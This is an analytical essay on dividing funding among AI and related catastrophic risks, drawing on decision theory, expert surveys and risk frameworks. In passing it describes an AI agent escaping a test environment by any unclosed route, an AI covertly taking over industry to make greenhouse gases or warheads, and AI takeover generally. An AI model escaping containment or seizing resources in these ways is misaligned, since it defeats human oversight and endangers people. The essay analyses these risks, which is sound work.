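The participants were members of the public, not policymakers, and the experiment assumed that every dollar spent on a risk reduced it by the same amount. The risks were very high, since Elga and colleagues generated the survival probabilities from a range of 1% to 99%. In a forum discussion of the study, one reader objected that when no risk is above 10%, the reductions nearly add up, so the funder can buy the largest reduction per dollar. Elga agreed that the difference is then modest. If people have a 90% chance of surviving one risk and a 99% chance of surviving another, a small cut in the larger risk does only 10% more good than an equal cut in the smaller one. If the chance of surviving the larger risk is 80%, the same cut does about 24% more good.

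People still make mistakes at lower risks. In *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*, participants earned money over 100 rounds, each with a 2.5%, 5% or 10% chance of "extinction", which wiped out their accumulated bonus and ended the game. In each round, they could pay a small amount to halve the risk, and pay again to halve it again. They spent too much on the small risks and too little on the larger ones, and went extinct more often than they would have with the best strategy. Since they faced one risk at a time, their mistake can't have come from failing to combine several risks. A funder who trusted the same intuition might give too much to minor dangers even where the multiplication hardly matters.

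### When to spread effort and when to concentrate it

The halving in that game is an example of diminishing returns, where each extra dollar does less than the one before. The first payment on a 10% risk removes 5 percentage points, the second removes 2.5 and the third would remove 1.25. The first payment on a 2.5% risk would also remove 1.25. A funder facing both risks should therefore put the first two payments toward the larger one and split the rest equally between them.

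Diminishing returns are the main reason to fund more than one kind of work. How far to spread the money depends on how quickly returns fall. The table shows the best split between a 10% risk and a 2.5% risk, assuming the risks are small enough that the reductions can be added together.

| How spending reduces each risk | Share for the 10% risk | Share for the 2.5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling of spending removes the same fraction of the original risk | 80% | 20% |
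| Quadrupling the spending doubles the amount removed | 94% | 6% |
| Each payment halves the remaining risk, with money for 2 payments | 100% | 0% |
| Each payment halves the remaining risk, with money for 10 payments | 60% | 40% |

The first row matches what Ord calls the Principle of Proportionality: if risks are equally tractable, or nobody knows which is more tractable, the world should divide its resources in proportion to how much each contributes to total risk. *A critique of The Precipice* objects that Ord does not justify this principle, and that the article it seems to come from states it only as a conjecture. The table supports the objection, because other simple assumptions about returns give very different splits.

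According to the critique, some risks are also clearly more tractable than others. Scientists understand biological threats fairly well, and most of the remaining obstacles involve engineering and policy. Researchers disagree about how an AI catastrophe would unfold, so the next dollar spent on AI risk may achieve less. This argument isn't conclusive, since a poorly understood field might still have cheap discoveries left to make, but it is a good reason not to base a budget on probabilities alone.

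Concentrating money is better than spreading it when projects need a minimum amount to achieve anything. If two projects each need $10 million and the funder has only $10 million, splitting it equally would achieve nothing. Security can work the same way. If an AI test environment has ten ways out, closing nine may barely slow down a capable agent, and most of the benefit comes from closing the last one. The funder should either pay to close all ten or spend the money elsewhere.

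Many projects probably have a threshold at first and diminishing returns later. A new laboratory does little until it has staff and computers, then becomes productive, and eventually runs out of its best ideas. A sensible funder would support fewer laboratories, give each enough to become productive, and move on before its best ideas run out. In Martin and Pindyck's model, the best plan depends on how the cost of prevention rises. If completely removing a risk is prohibitively expensive, partly reducing several can be best. If the cost doesn't rise steeply, the best plan usually averts some catastrophes completely, ignores others and partly reduces the risk of at most one. Uncertainty about the probabilities can be another reason to spread effort.

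### One donor and the whole world

Landsburg's advice to give everything to the best opportunity usually suits small donors, but society as a whole spends enough to run into diminishing returns, so it should fund many kinds of work.

Ord connects the two with a rule that *A critique of The Precipice* endorses: each person or group should move the world's spending towards the ideal split. Suppose the ideal split is 80% to 20%, as in the table's first row, but the world spends $90 million on the 10% risk and $10 million on the 2.5% risk. The next dollar then does 2.25 times as much good on the smaller risk as on the larger one. A donor with $1 million should give all of it to the smaller risk, even though they think the other risk is four times as large and want the world to spend four times as much on it.

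The same reasoning applies to overlap with proposals that others have funded. If another funder has already paid for A in the first example, a donor who can afford one more proposal should choose C, which would avert 7 more units of harm, over B, which has a higher score but would avert only 1 more.

Donors therefore need to know one another's plans. In the example with two risks, balancing spending would take $12.5 million. If 30 donors each noticed the gap and gave $1 million to the smaller risk without telling anyone, they would overshoot, and the last several gifts would have done more good on the larger risk. Thresholds cause the opposite problem, because ten donors who could together finish a $10 million project may each decide that their own $1 million would achieve nothing. Donors can avoid both mistakes by publishing their plans or giving through a common fund.

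Large funders spend enough to change the value of the next dollar, so they should usually fund several kinds of work. They still need to look at what others are doing before they choose.

### Whether attention to extinction crowds out present harms

Public attention is limited too, and critics of the focus on extinction often say that it distracts people from harms AI already causes. The *Nature* editorial that Price answered made this complaint and called fearmongering about existential risk "not constructive". If the critics are right, warnings about extinction draw attention away from present harms even when they take no funding from work on them.

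Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the US and the UK. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential threat. Others read headlines about AI's immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcomes were and how large their impact would be, although not every experiment included all three ratings.

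The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the first and third experiments. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause them by 0.18 points. People considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they read.

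One result does suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, and the effect did not appear in the larger third experiment.

This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make most people stop caring about present harms, at least straight away. It is weaker evidence about politics and funding, because a survey participant can rate both problems as serious without giving anything up, while legislatures have limited time for hearings and newspapers have limited space on the front page. The headlines were also a single brief exposure, whereas the critics worry about years of coverage. To find out whether attention to existential risk crowds out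 other work, researchers would need to track what legislators debate and what funders support as coverage rises and falls.

Public attention to AI risks can also grow, since someone who first hears about AI through a story on extinction may go on to support rules against deepfakes, and someone angry about deepfakes may later take loss of control seriously. If that happens often, attention to one risk helps the other in public debate. A funder with a fixed budget still has to choose between them, but people who speak publicly about AI risks have less reason to treat every mention of one as a loss for the other.

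## Choosing when the probabilities are unknown

Nobody can work out the chance of an AI takeover from past frequencies, because there have been no takeovers. Blackouts have happened many times, but none has led to an existential catastrophe, so nobody can tell from the record how often one would. A funder choosing between the control grant and the grid grant therefore faces ambiguity, which is uncertainty about the probabilities. Philosophers and analysts have proposed several rules for such choices, and they lead to different choices of grant.

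### Whether to estimate at all

Some critics think nobody should put numbers on these risks. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that extinction caused by AI is too unlike past events for anyone to predict its odds from them. The Industrial Revolution, for example, is no evidence of whether people could lose control of a superintelligent system. Past events can still offer qualitative lessons, but on this view the numbers are not justified well enough to guide public policy.

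A 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal is also sceptical of "p(doom)", the probability that AI destroys humanity. It proposes judging AI safety by catastrophic risks instead of extinction, and uses a 2025 study by the research organisation RAND to illustrate the problem with focusing on extinction. RAND ruled out extinction through nuclear war because there aren't enough usable warheads, although hundreds of millions or even billions of people could die. It considered extinction through geoengineering plausible because AI might secretly produce huge amounts of very potent greenhouse gases. The essay reasonably suggests that an AI system that could secretly take over enough industry to do this could also make more warheads.

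These are good reasons to distrust a precise figure, but a funder who refuses to estimate still has to spend the money somewhere. Writing down an estimate at least lets other people challenge the assumption behind that choice. A funder who picks the grid grant for its effect on existential risk is betting, even without a written estimate, that an attack would add more than the break-even figure of about 1.67 percentage points.

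The essay's proposal also depends on rough probabilities. If only people alive today count, a nuclear war that killed 2 billion people would be a quarter as bad as extinction. It would have a larger expected impact than extinction only if it were more than four times as likely.

### Tiny probabilities of vast stakes

Expected value has a well-known problem when the stakes are enormous, as in the argument from future generations. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* describes a donor with $2,000 who can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research with a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. Expected value favours the research even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰. Fanaticism is the view that, however small the probability and however good the safe option, some finite prize is large enough to make the gamble better.

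Wilkinson finds this counterintuitive but thinks the alternatives are worse. A 99.9999% chance of saving 10 billion lives seems better than saving one life for certain. Multiplying the chance by 0.999999 again, in return for vastly more lives, seems better still. After about 28 million such steps, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a trillion, although every step looked like an improvement. People who reject the conclusion must accept that, at some point, no number of extra lives could make up for a tiny drop in probability.

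Wilkinson admits that some people will accept that, so he adds other arguments. One is that people who reject fanaticism must let their choices depend on remote events they can't affect, such as how well life went in ancient Egypt. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) responds to a related argument of Wilkinson's. Russell argues that the general principle behind it conflicts with fanaticism, although a restricted version can support fanaticism. He concludes that every consistent view is "very strange". Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends the Egypt argument against Russell and other critics.

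The usual ways of avoiding fanaticism may not help with AI risk. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) points out that work on existential risk normally makes a small change to a middling probability, as one vote does in a close election. The control grant, for example, cuts the chance of takeover from 2% to 1.8%, and neither takeover nor survival is unlikely enough for a funder to dismiss. Tarsney shows that small changes like this can still outweigh a guaranteed benefit even after capping value or discounting the most extreme outcomes. He suggests a middle position, in which people are not rationally required to make either fanatical or anti-fanatical choices and may have no settled preference between some options.

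Vast stakes don't necessarily favour the control grant, because someone who believes in cascades can attach the same stakes to a grid attack. If both grants could prevent the loss of 10⁵² future lives, the size of the future cancels out, and the better grant is again the one that cuts existential risk more. Expected value therefore depends most on the estimates with the least evidence behind them.

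### Avoiding the worst outcomes

People who reject expected value often say they are risk-averse, but the term covers several attitudes. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of doing good, distinguishes three in its report *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*: especially wanting to avoid the worst outcomes for the world, wanting to avoid efforts that may make no difference or do harm, and wanting to avoid options with unknown probabilities. A person can have any of these attitudes without the others.

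The philosopher Lara Buchak developed the leading theory of the first attitude, called risk-weighted expected utility. An option's expected value is the value of its worst outcome plus each possible improvement on that outcome multiplied by the chance of doing at least that well. Buchak's theory uses the same sum but adjusts each chance to reflect the person's attitude to risk. A cautious person might square it, so that a 50% chance of an improvement counts as 25%.

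Buchak used the theory to compare kinds of charity. Suppose the future has a 10% chance of being terrible (worth −100), an 80% chance of being ordinary (0) and a 10% chance of being wonderful (100). Each programme in the table adds one unit of expected value, and the last column shows how much that programme is worth to someone who squares the chances.

| Programme | Effect | Expected gain | Risk-weighted gain |
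|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance against disaster | Terrible future falls from 10% to 9% | 1 | 1.81 |
| Reliable benefit | Ordinary future improves by 1.25 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Bet on a wonderful future | Wonderful future rises from 10% to 11% | 1 | 0.21 |

If takeover is among the worst outcomes, the control grant is insurance. It will probably turn out to have been unnecessary, but a cautious person would still choose it over a reliable benefit, because it helps in the cases they most want to guard against. The grid grant is partly insurance and partly a reliable benefit, because it prevents ordinary blackouts and may also prevent a catastrophe that follows from one.

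Some futures could be worse than extinction. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, adds the possibility of a billion years of misery, perhaps with most people enslaved by a small ruling group. In his model, the probability of extinction in the next century is one in 100, that of a long happy future is one in 100,000, and that of an equally long miserable one is one in 10 million. Most of the remaining probability goes to mediocre futures. Preventing extinction makes all the other futures more likely in the same proportion.

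Expected value strongly favours preventing extinction, because the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one. Pettigrew then applies Buchak's theory to a moderately cautious person, who would take 35 units of some good for certain over an even chance of 100 or nothing. For this person, the happy future counts as if its probability were about one in 32 million, and the miserable one as if it were about one in 7 million. Preventing extinction makes both futures more likely, but the miserable one has almost five times the weight, so the theory ranks preventing extinction below doing nothing and hastening extinction above it.

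Pettigrew doesn't recommend this. He expects many people to treat it as a reason to reject the moral assumptions that led to it, and stays agnostic himself. The result also depends on his figures. If the miserable future were ten times less likely, the same person would favour preventing extinction. In any case, someone worried about endless misery could work on making the future better, for example by preventing permanent dictatorships. For AI, giving extra weight to the worst outcomes may therefore favour work on preventing such dictatorships over work on preventing extinction.

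A funder also takes risks on behalf of other people, who may be more cautious than the funder. Pettigrew imagines the leader of a group of eight roped climbers, five of whom would risk serious injury to reach the summit while three would rather go down. He thinks the leader should turn back, because a choice that could seriously harm people should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. This principle is plausible for climbers whose wishes the leader knows, but it is much harder to apply to future generations, since nobody knows their attitudes and today's choices partly determine who they will be.

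### Avoiding efforts that make no difference

In the earlier example, the control grant has a 0.2% chance of preventing a takeover, and the grid grant has a 12% chance of preventing an attack. Someone who mainly wants to avoid wasting money will prefer the grid grant, even if the control grant does more expected good. This attitude is common among donors and can easily rule out all work on extinction. Someone maximizing expected value would give up a certain rescue of 10 people for any chance above 1% of saving 1,000. According to one of Rethink Priorities' models, someone who would insist on at least a 3% chance before making that trade should reject every existential-risk project included in the analysis.

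Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, object that this attitude is a concern about one's own contribution and can conflict with wanting the world to go well. In a version of their example, a coin toss and the donor's choice together determine how good the world will be:

| Choice | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
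| Option B | 10 | 21 |

Option B is better for the world. Each option has an even chance of a worse or a better result. The worse result is 10 for both, but the better result is 21 for B and 20 for A. However, A always improves the world by 10, while B improves it by either 0 or 21, so a donor who strongly dislikes making no difference will choose A.

Groups of such donors can do worse still. Greaves and colleagues describe two people who can each choose a safe project or a risky one. Each safe project saves two lives but does a little harm. Each risky project saves either four lives or none, and exactly one of the two will succeed. Together they save four lives whether both play safe or both take the risk, but playing safe also causes some harm. AI safety could easily have this structure if two research programmes rest on opposite assumptions, only one of which is true. Funders who each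 insist on a visible result would leave both programmes without money.

Greaves and colleagues don't claim that wanting to make a difference is always wrong, and a person might reasonably want it as part of a meaningful life. But it is a poor reason for a foundation to prefer the grid grant, because it doesn't matter to the people at risk whether the difference came from that foundation's money.

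### Avoiding unknown probabilities

Someone who dislikes ambiguity can calculate an option's expected value under each plausible set of probabilities, then give extra weight to the lowest result. If the attack could add anywhere from 0.1 to 5 percentage points to existential risk, the grid grant's gain is between 0.012 and 0.6 points. With three-quarters of the weight on the lowest figure and the rest on the highest, the grant's value is 0.75 × 0.012 + 0.25 × 0.6, or about 0.16 points, which is less than the control grant's 0.2.

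But the control grant's estimated gain of 0.2 points is uncertain too. If it could be anything from zero to 0.4, the same calculation gives only 0.1, and the grid grant ranks higher. Dislike of ambiguity favours whichever grant has the better-supported estimate, so it doesn't consistently favour either side of the dispute. Often it most clearly favours a third option, such as malaria nets, whose benefits researchers have measured.

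The details of a project can matter more than the cause it serves. Rethink Priorities modelled two kinds of project to reduce existential risk. One was risky but had a large expected benefit, and the other was more conservative, with a higher chance of helping and a lower chance of backfiring. For someone sufficiently averse to ambiguity, the risky kind was worse than doing nothing, but the conservative kind could still be a good choice.

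### When nobody knows whether an action helps

Ambiguity can extend to whether an action does more good than harm in the long run. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves distinguishes a simple form of this problem from a complex one. The simple form affects almost every action. Holding up a stranger for a minute could change who is born a century from now, but there is no reason to expect the change to be good rather than bad, so people can ignore it. In the complex form, there are specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects, and nobody knows how to weigh them.

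Both grants have the complex form. Research on controlling AI could prevent a takeover, but could also make advanced systems commercially useful sooner and speed up the race to build them. Protecting the grid could prevent a collapse, but could also prevent the warning that would have led to reform, or keep data centres running during a takeover. DiGiovanni (2026) argues for a broader version of the problem in *Cluelessness*, which starts from the fact that people are unaware of many possible consequences of their actions.

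Cluelessness weakens the cascade argument more than the case for direct work on extinction, at least if the funder counts only people alive today. Each extra link in a chain of causes is another place where the effect could go the wrong way. If an analyst has an 80% chance of correctly judging whether each link raises or lowers the next risk, the chance of getting the overall direction right falls to about 61% with three links, even allowing for pairs of mistakes that cancel out. Direct work usually needs fewer links, although a claim like "this research will make AI safer" can depend on several unstated ones.

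The grid grant may still be justified even if the cascade argument is weak. A funder who decides that both grants' effects on existential risk are unknowable can still count the blackout deaths the grid grant would prevent, earlier estimated at 12,000 in expectation, because that estimate doesn't depend on any theory of how civilisation collapses. The control grant has much less to justify it if its effect on takeover is unknowable.

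The case for direct work also becomes less secure for someone who counts future generations, because it then depends on the assumption that the long future it protects would be good. That assumption causes problems in Pettigrew's model.

### Comparing regrets

In robust decision-making, analysts test each option in many plausible futures to avoid relying on one best estimate. They find the conditions under which each option fails and look for one that does acceptably well in most of the futures. Rethink Priorities similarly looks for options that do well under several theories of choice. In its animal welfare example, corporate campaigns on behalf of chickens were never the worst option under the theories it tried.

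Minimax regret is a more exact rule. The regret of a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best choice would have been, and the rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The table applies the rule to the two grants, with gains in percentage points of existential risk removed. The expected gain assumes a 20% chance that the higher figure is correct.

| Grant | Gain if an attack adds 0.1 points | Gain if an attack adds 5 points | Expected gain | Largest regret |
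|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Grid | 0.012 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.188 |

Expected value favours the control grant, and would do so as long as the higher figure had less than a 32% chance of being right. Minimax regret favours the grid grant, because the loss from missing a strong cascade would be larger than the loss from guarding against a weak one. A funder who wanted to guarantee at least 0.1 points would choose the control grant, the only one that achieves this in both columns.

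Minimax regret doesn't use probabilities, but it depends heavily on which possibilities the analyst includes. If the higher figure were 3 points instead of 5, the control grant would have the smaller maximum regret. Adding a third proposal can also change the result. Suppose it would remove 0.5 points if cascades are weak and nothing if they are strong. The grid grant's largest regret then rises to 0.488, so the rule switches to the control grant, even though it would not select the new proposal. It makes little sense for a rejected proposal to determine which of the other two is better.

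If the funder can split the money and each option's gain is proportional to its funding, giving roughly two-thirds to the grid and one-third to control minimizes the maximum regret, at about 0.13 points. The funder therefore has a reason to diversify even without diminishing returns.

### Paying to find out more

The funder could also pay for research before choosing. The value of information is how much better the funder expects to do with the findings than without them. In the table, the best choice without research is the control grant, with a gain of 0.2 points. If a study could show for certain which column is true, the funder would choose the grid grant 20% of the time and the control grant otherwise. The expected gain would be 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.28 points. The study would therefore be worth up to about 29% of the budget, if a smaller grant reduced the gain in proportion.

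Real studies are less reliable. A study that gave the right answer 80% of the time would be worth about a seventh of the budget. A study that was right less than about 65% of the time would be worth nothing, because even if it found strong cascades, the control grant would still be the better choice.

Some research on cascades is therefore much more useful than the rest. Counting past blackouts more precisely won't affect the funder's choice unless researchers also learn how often blackouts cause lasting disorder. Even then, the likelihood of disorder leading to extinction would remain a guess, so a good study might still leave the funder unsure. The study could also take so long that the chance to prevent an attack has passed.

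A sceptic might object that cluelessness affects learning too, since nobody can be sure that more knowledge will lead to better results. *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* questions this, because people manage to learn in many other fields and trying to help everyone impartially doesn't seem so different. It is reasonable to hope for such learning about the early links in a cascade, where there are events to observe.

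### Dividing money between worldviews

Sometimes a funder is uncertain about values as well as facts, and more research may not settle the matter. Worldview diversification means giving each plausible set of beliefs and values its own budget, then spending each budget on whatever looks best from that point of view. Coefficient Giving took this approach when it was called Open Philanthropy.

Worldview diversification keeps one worldview from getting the whole budget just because its estimates are larger. Suppose a funder gives a 1% chance to a view on which the control grant does 10,000 units of good and the grid grant does none, and a 99% chance to a view on which the grid grant does one unit and the control grant does none. The expected value is 100 units for the control grant and 0.99 for the grid grant, so maximizing expected value gives all the money to control. Worldview diversification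 might give control 1% of the budget, or somewhat more because the stakes are so high on the first view.

The budget sizes are hard to justify. Someone could increase a worldview's share by dividing it into two similar ones, and there is no agreed way to compare units of good across worldviews. If one worldview is correct, most of the money may also go to much less important work. The method makes more sense for a large foundation than for a small donor, who can support one worldview and leave the others to other people.

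### Precaution depends on what counts as one decision

The precautionary principle applies more to governments than to funders. Roughly, it is the rule that a decision-maker should reject a policy with a sufficient chance of causing very serious harm, even if the expected benefits are larger. Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, argues that what the principle recommends depends on how many decisions people judge together, so it may not always support a ban on dangerous AI systems.

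Suppose a government would forbid anything with more than a 0.1% chance of causing human extinction. A company wants to release a system that adds a 0.001% chance, well below the limit, so the government approves it. If the government approves 1,000 such systems and the risks add up, the total is about 1%, ten times the limit. The principle doesn't specify whether to judge the releases separately or together, and Vredenburgh expects politicians to judge them separately, as they often have with climate change.

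Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne analysed the ways humanity might survive advanced AI. One is a technical plateau, where AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity. Vredenburgh replies that a plateau would offer less protection if Kasirzadeh is right about accumulating harms, because ordinary AI systems could still weaken the institutions that depend on them.

Humanity might also survive if an accident frightens people into banning dangerous AI. Vredenburgh thinks this is less likely to work when harms accumulate. Before the financial crisis, banks with too little cash could borrow from one another, so their growing weakness didn't cause the failures that might have led to stricter rules. A shock large enough to get attention may then be too large to contain. Vredenburgh also objects to regulators keeping safety rules weak in the hope of a useful accident, because that would treat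 the victims merely as a means of protecting everyone else.

Vredenburgh instead suggests adapting the stress tests that central banks use to check whether banks could survive a sudden shock. For AI, a government might test whether hospitals, payment systems and power companies could keep working if a model they all used failed. Researchers would still have to develop such tests for whole societies, but the tests wouldn't require knowing the probability of the failure, and they could reveal a dangerous dependence that looks harmless when regulators approve each system separately.

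## How experts, AI companies and governments rank AI risks

Organisations mostly rank AI risks using severity scales, checklists and categories, and rarely calculate expected impact in full. The choice between these tools can change which risks rank highest, even when everyone agrees on the evidence.

### A survey of 272 experts

Few surveys had compared AI risks with one another before Saeri, Graham and colleagues published *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* in June 2026. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025.

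The survey covered 24 risks, from toxic content to AI systems that pursue goals of their own, over the five years to late 2030. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five severity levels, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to something like democracy or privacy on a similar scale.

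The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments continue what they already do but add no new measures aimed at AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the second description short and accept that experts may have imagined quite different policies.

Under business as usual, the average expert gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), power centralisation (11%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 fell below 5%.

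The label "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers harm that people deliberately cause with AI. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception or weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or the AI system's own goals.

The experts also rated AI users and the public as the most vulnerable to nearly every risk, but gave most of the responsibility for addressing them to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the researchers' own summary, concludes that voluntary action by developers is not enough, because a company that slows down for safety bears the cost while everyone shares the benefit. This economic argument is sound, but it doesn't depend on the survey.

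The experts rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors. They rated each sector separately, so the ratings don't show whether a failure in finance would spread to hospitals.

### Each measure gives a different order

The table shows the five risks with the highest mean severity. For the last column, each expert chose the three risks that concerned them most.

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations | Experts who chose it as a top concern |
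|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 21.6% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | Not in the top five |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | 23.5% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% | Not in the top five |

The five are practically tied on mean severity, with 0.05 points between the first and the last. The estimated chance of catastrophic harm is more than one and a half times as high for dangerous capabilities as for false information, but that gap is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals (16.9–26.4% and 8.9–18.1%) overlap slightly.

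The two measures differ because a mean treats every step on the scale as equal. Suppose one risk has a 20% chance of catastrophic harm (level 5) and otherwise causes substantial harm (level 3). Its mean is 3.4. A second risk has an even chance of substantial or severe harm (level 4), so its mean is 3.5. The second risk would rank higher, although severe harm stops at a million deaths and catastrophic harm has no upper limit. A funder who cares about expected impact should give much more weight to the catastrophic column than to the mean.

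Competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems, ties for first place by mean severity. With pragmatic mitigations, its chance of causing catastrophe falls to 7%, below the figure for environmental harm. This drop may not show that the race is easy to slow, because, as Saeri and colleagues caution, a higher risk has more room to fall and experts may have been thinking of measures already under way. Room to fall probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since the risk from the race also falls more in relative terms, by over half compared with about 44% for dangerous capabilities. That comparison is rough, because the groups of experts who rated the two risks only partly overlapped.

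The list of top concerns is different again, with disinformation and influence third and the loss of a shared reality tied for fourth with dangerous capabilities. Overreliance on AI came eighth among concerns but twentieth by severity. One reason may be that all the experts could choose any risk as a concern but rated severity only in fields they knew. They may also care about harms that the severity scale doesn't capture well, such as people becoming emotionally dependent on chatbots.

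Some ratings come from small groups. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk, with the fewest rating environmental harm, one of the five risks that stayed above 10%.

### One label for a million deaths and for extinction

The catastrophic level starts at a million deaths and also includes threats to humanity's existence. Extinction would kill about 8,000 times as many people as that minimum. Rozell identified this problem in scales whose top category has no upper limit. Two experts could both give a risk a 20% chance of catastrophe, and the survey would count them as agreeing even if one was thinking of a pandemic that kills 2 million people and the other of extinction.

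These results can't settle whether funders should concentrate on the worst outcomes, because nobody asked how much of the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is a chance of extinction.

The different kinds of harm at each level aren't well matched in severity either. Saeri and colleagues suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million, yet the scale puts it at the same level as a $100 billion loss. One example of catastrophic infrastructure harm is several countries without power. Read literally, that would include the blackout of 28 April 2025, when Spain and Portugal lost power together and had nearly all of it back by the next morning. However, the scale describes this level as collapse across a continent or the whole world.

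The time period may have raised some estimates. One expert on discrimination thought it would be hard to keep its cost below $20 billion a year with pragmatic measures. Over five years that adds up to $100 billion, so an expert who counted the total could call discrimination catastrophic without expecting any single disaster. Another might have counted only large events. The answer format may also have affected estimates, because people who divide points among five boxes often leave a few in every box. Both might help explain why the estimated chance of catastrophe was at least 5% even for toxic content with mitigations in place.

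This loose definition is useful to people who worry about lesser harms because it includes damage that accumulates slowly, provided the damage comes from a single kind of risk.

### What nobody asked the experts

The chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 depends partly on whether the 18 risks rated at 10% or more would happen together. If each had exactly a 10% chance and all were independent, it would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If all 18 would happen in the same futures, it would be only 10%. Saeri and colleagues expect catastrophes to be correlated but did not ask for this combined chance, so their survey doesn't support the conclusion that some catastrophe is nearly certain.

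The categories also overlap. If competition leads a company to release a model too early, and the model helps someone build a biological weapon, the disaster could count under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. Adding the three estimates would count the same deaths three times.

The ratings also don't measure interactions between risks separately. An expert who thinks false information would make a pandemic deadlier could include those extra deaths in the rating for false information or leave them out. The 12.8% may therefore include a large allowance for cascades or none. One of the 24 categories, risks from interactions between AI agents, mentions cascading failures, but only among AI systems, not the wider kind Kasirzadeh describes. To measure knock-on effects, researchers would have to ask how likely a catastrophe is if false information gets much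 worse, and how likely one is if false information doesn't.

The experts also did not judge which mitigations would work or what they would cost. The difference between the two scenarios is the survey's closest estimate of a marginal reduction, but it combines the effects of every measure an expert had in mind, so a funder can't use it to compare the control grant with the grid grant.

The panel may also be more worried than most people who know about AI, because its members work on AI risks, some nominated themselves, and each rated the risks in their own field. They disagreed most about the chance of the worst outcomes, especially for risks with no past cases, such as misaligned AI. The survey is good evidence that many specialists take a wide range of AI risks seriously, but its percentages are too loosely defined to use for dividing a budget among those risks.

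### Forecasting tournaments use a higher bar

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) debated and estimated long-term risks. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. This gap is a reason to be cautious about surveys that include only specialists.

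Saeri and colleagues cite tournament estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. Their own highest figure is more than 60 times the top of that range, but the tournaments defined a catastrophe as killing over 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues use a lower threshold, which far more disasters would meet, so someone could consistently believe both numbers.

A disaster that meets the higher bar can have a larger expected impact even if it is much less likely. A 20% chance of a disaster that kills a million people means 200,000 expected deaths, while a 0.1% chance of one that kills 800 million means 800,000. A list that includes only risks with at least a 10% chance of catastrophe would leave out the second disaster, even though its expected impact is four times as large.

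Saeri and colleagues say that their results agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. But the question they cite, from the forecasting site Metaculus, is about 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss, which is a much lower threshold for deaths than theirs and a higher one for money. A factor of ten is also a loose standard, because 20% and 2% would count as agreement.

### The general standard

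Many organisations manage risk under ISO 31000, an international standard that applies to any kind of risk. As Saeri and colleagues summarise it, organisations should rank risks by expected impact, which is impact weighted by likelihood, and then divide effort in proportion to expected harm. Dividing effort this way resembles Ord's Principle of Proportionality, which gives the best budget only if returns on effort diminish in a particular way.

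The 2018 edition of the standard does allow for cascades. It lists "complexity and connectivity" among the things to consider when analysing a risk, along with how well existing controls work and how confident the analyst is. It doesn't prescribe a calculation for any of these, so an organisation could follow it with either a careful network model or a one-sentence description.

ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", meaning the objectives of the organisation using the standard. A bank would therefore have more reason to study how an AI failure elsewhere could reach it than how its own failure could damage hospitals or public trust. Even if every organisation followed the standard perfectly, some knock-on effects could still be nobody's responsibility.

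### How a risk gets onto OpenAI's list

AI developers face a narrower question, which is what to test their models for before release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) answers it with five criteria. The company closely tracks a capability only if the risk it creates is:

- **Plausible:** someone can describe how the capability would lead to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can follow how close a model is to making that harm possible.
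- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or would have no feasible way to stop it.

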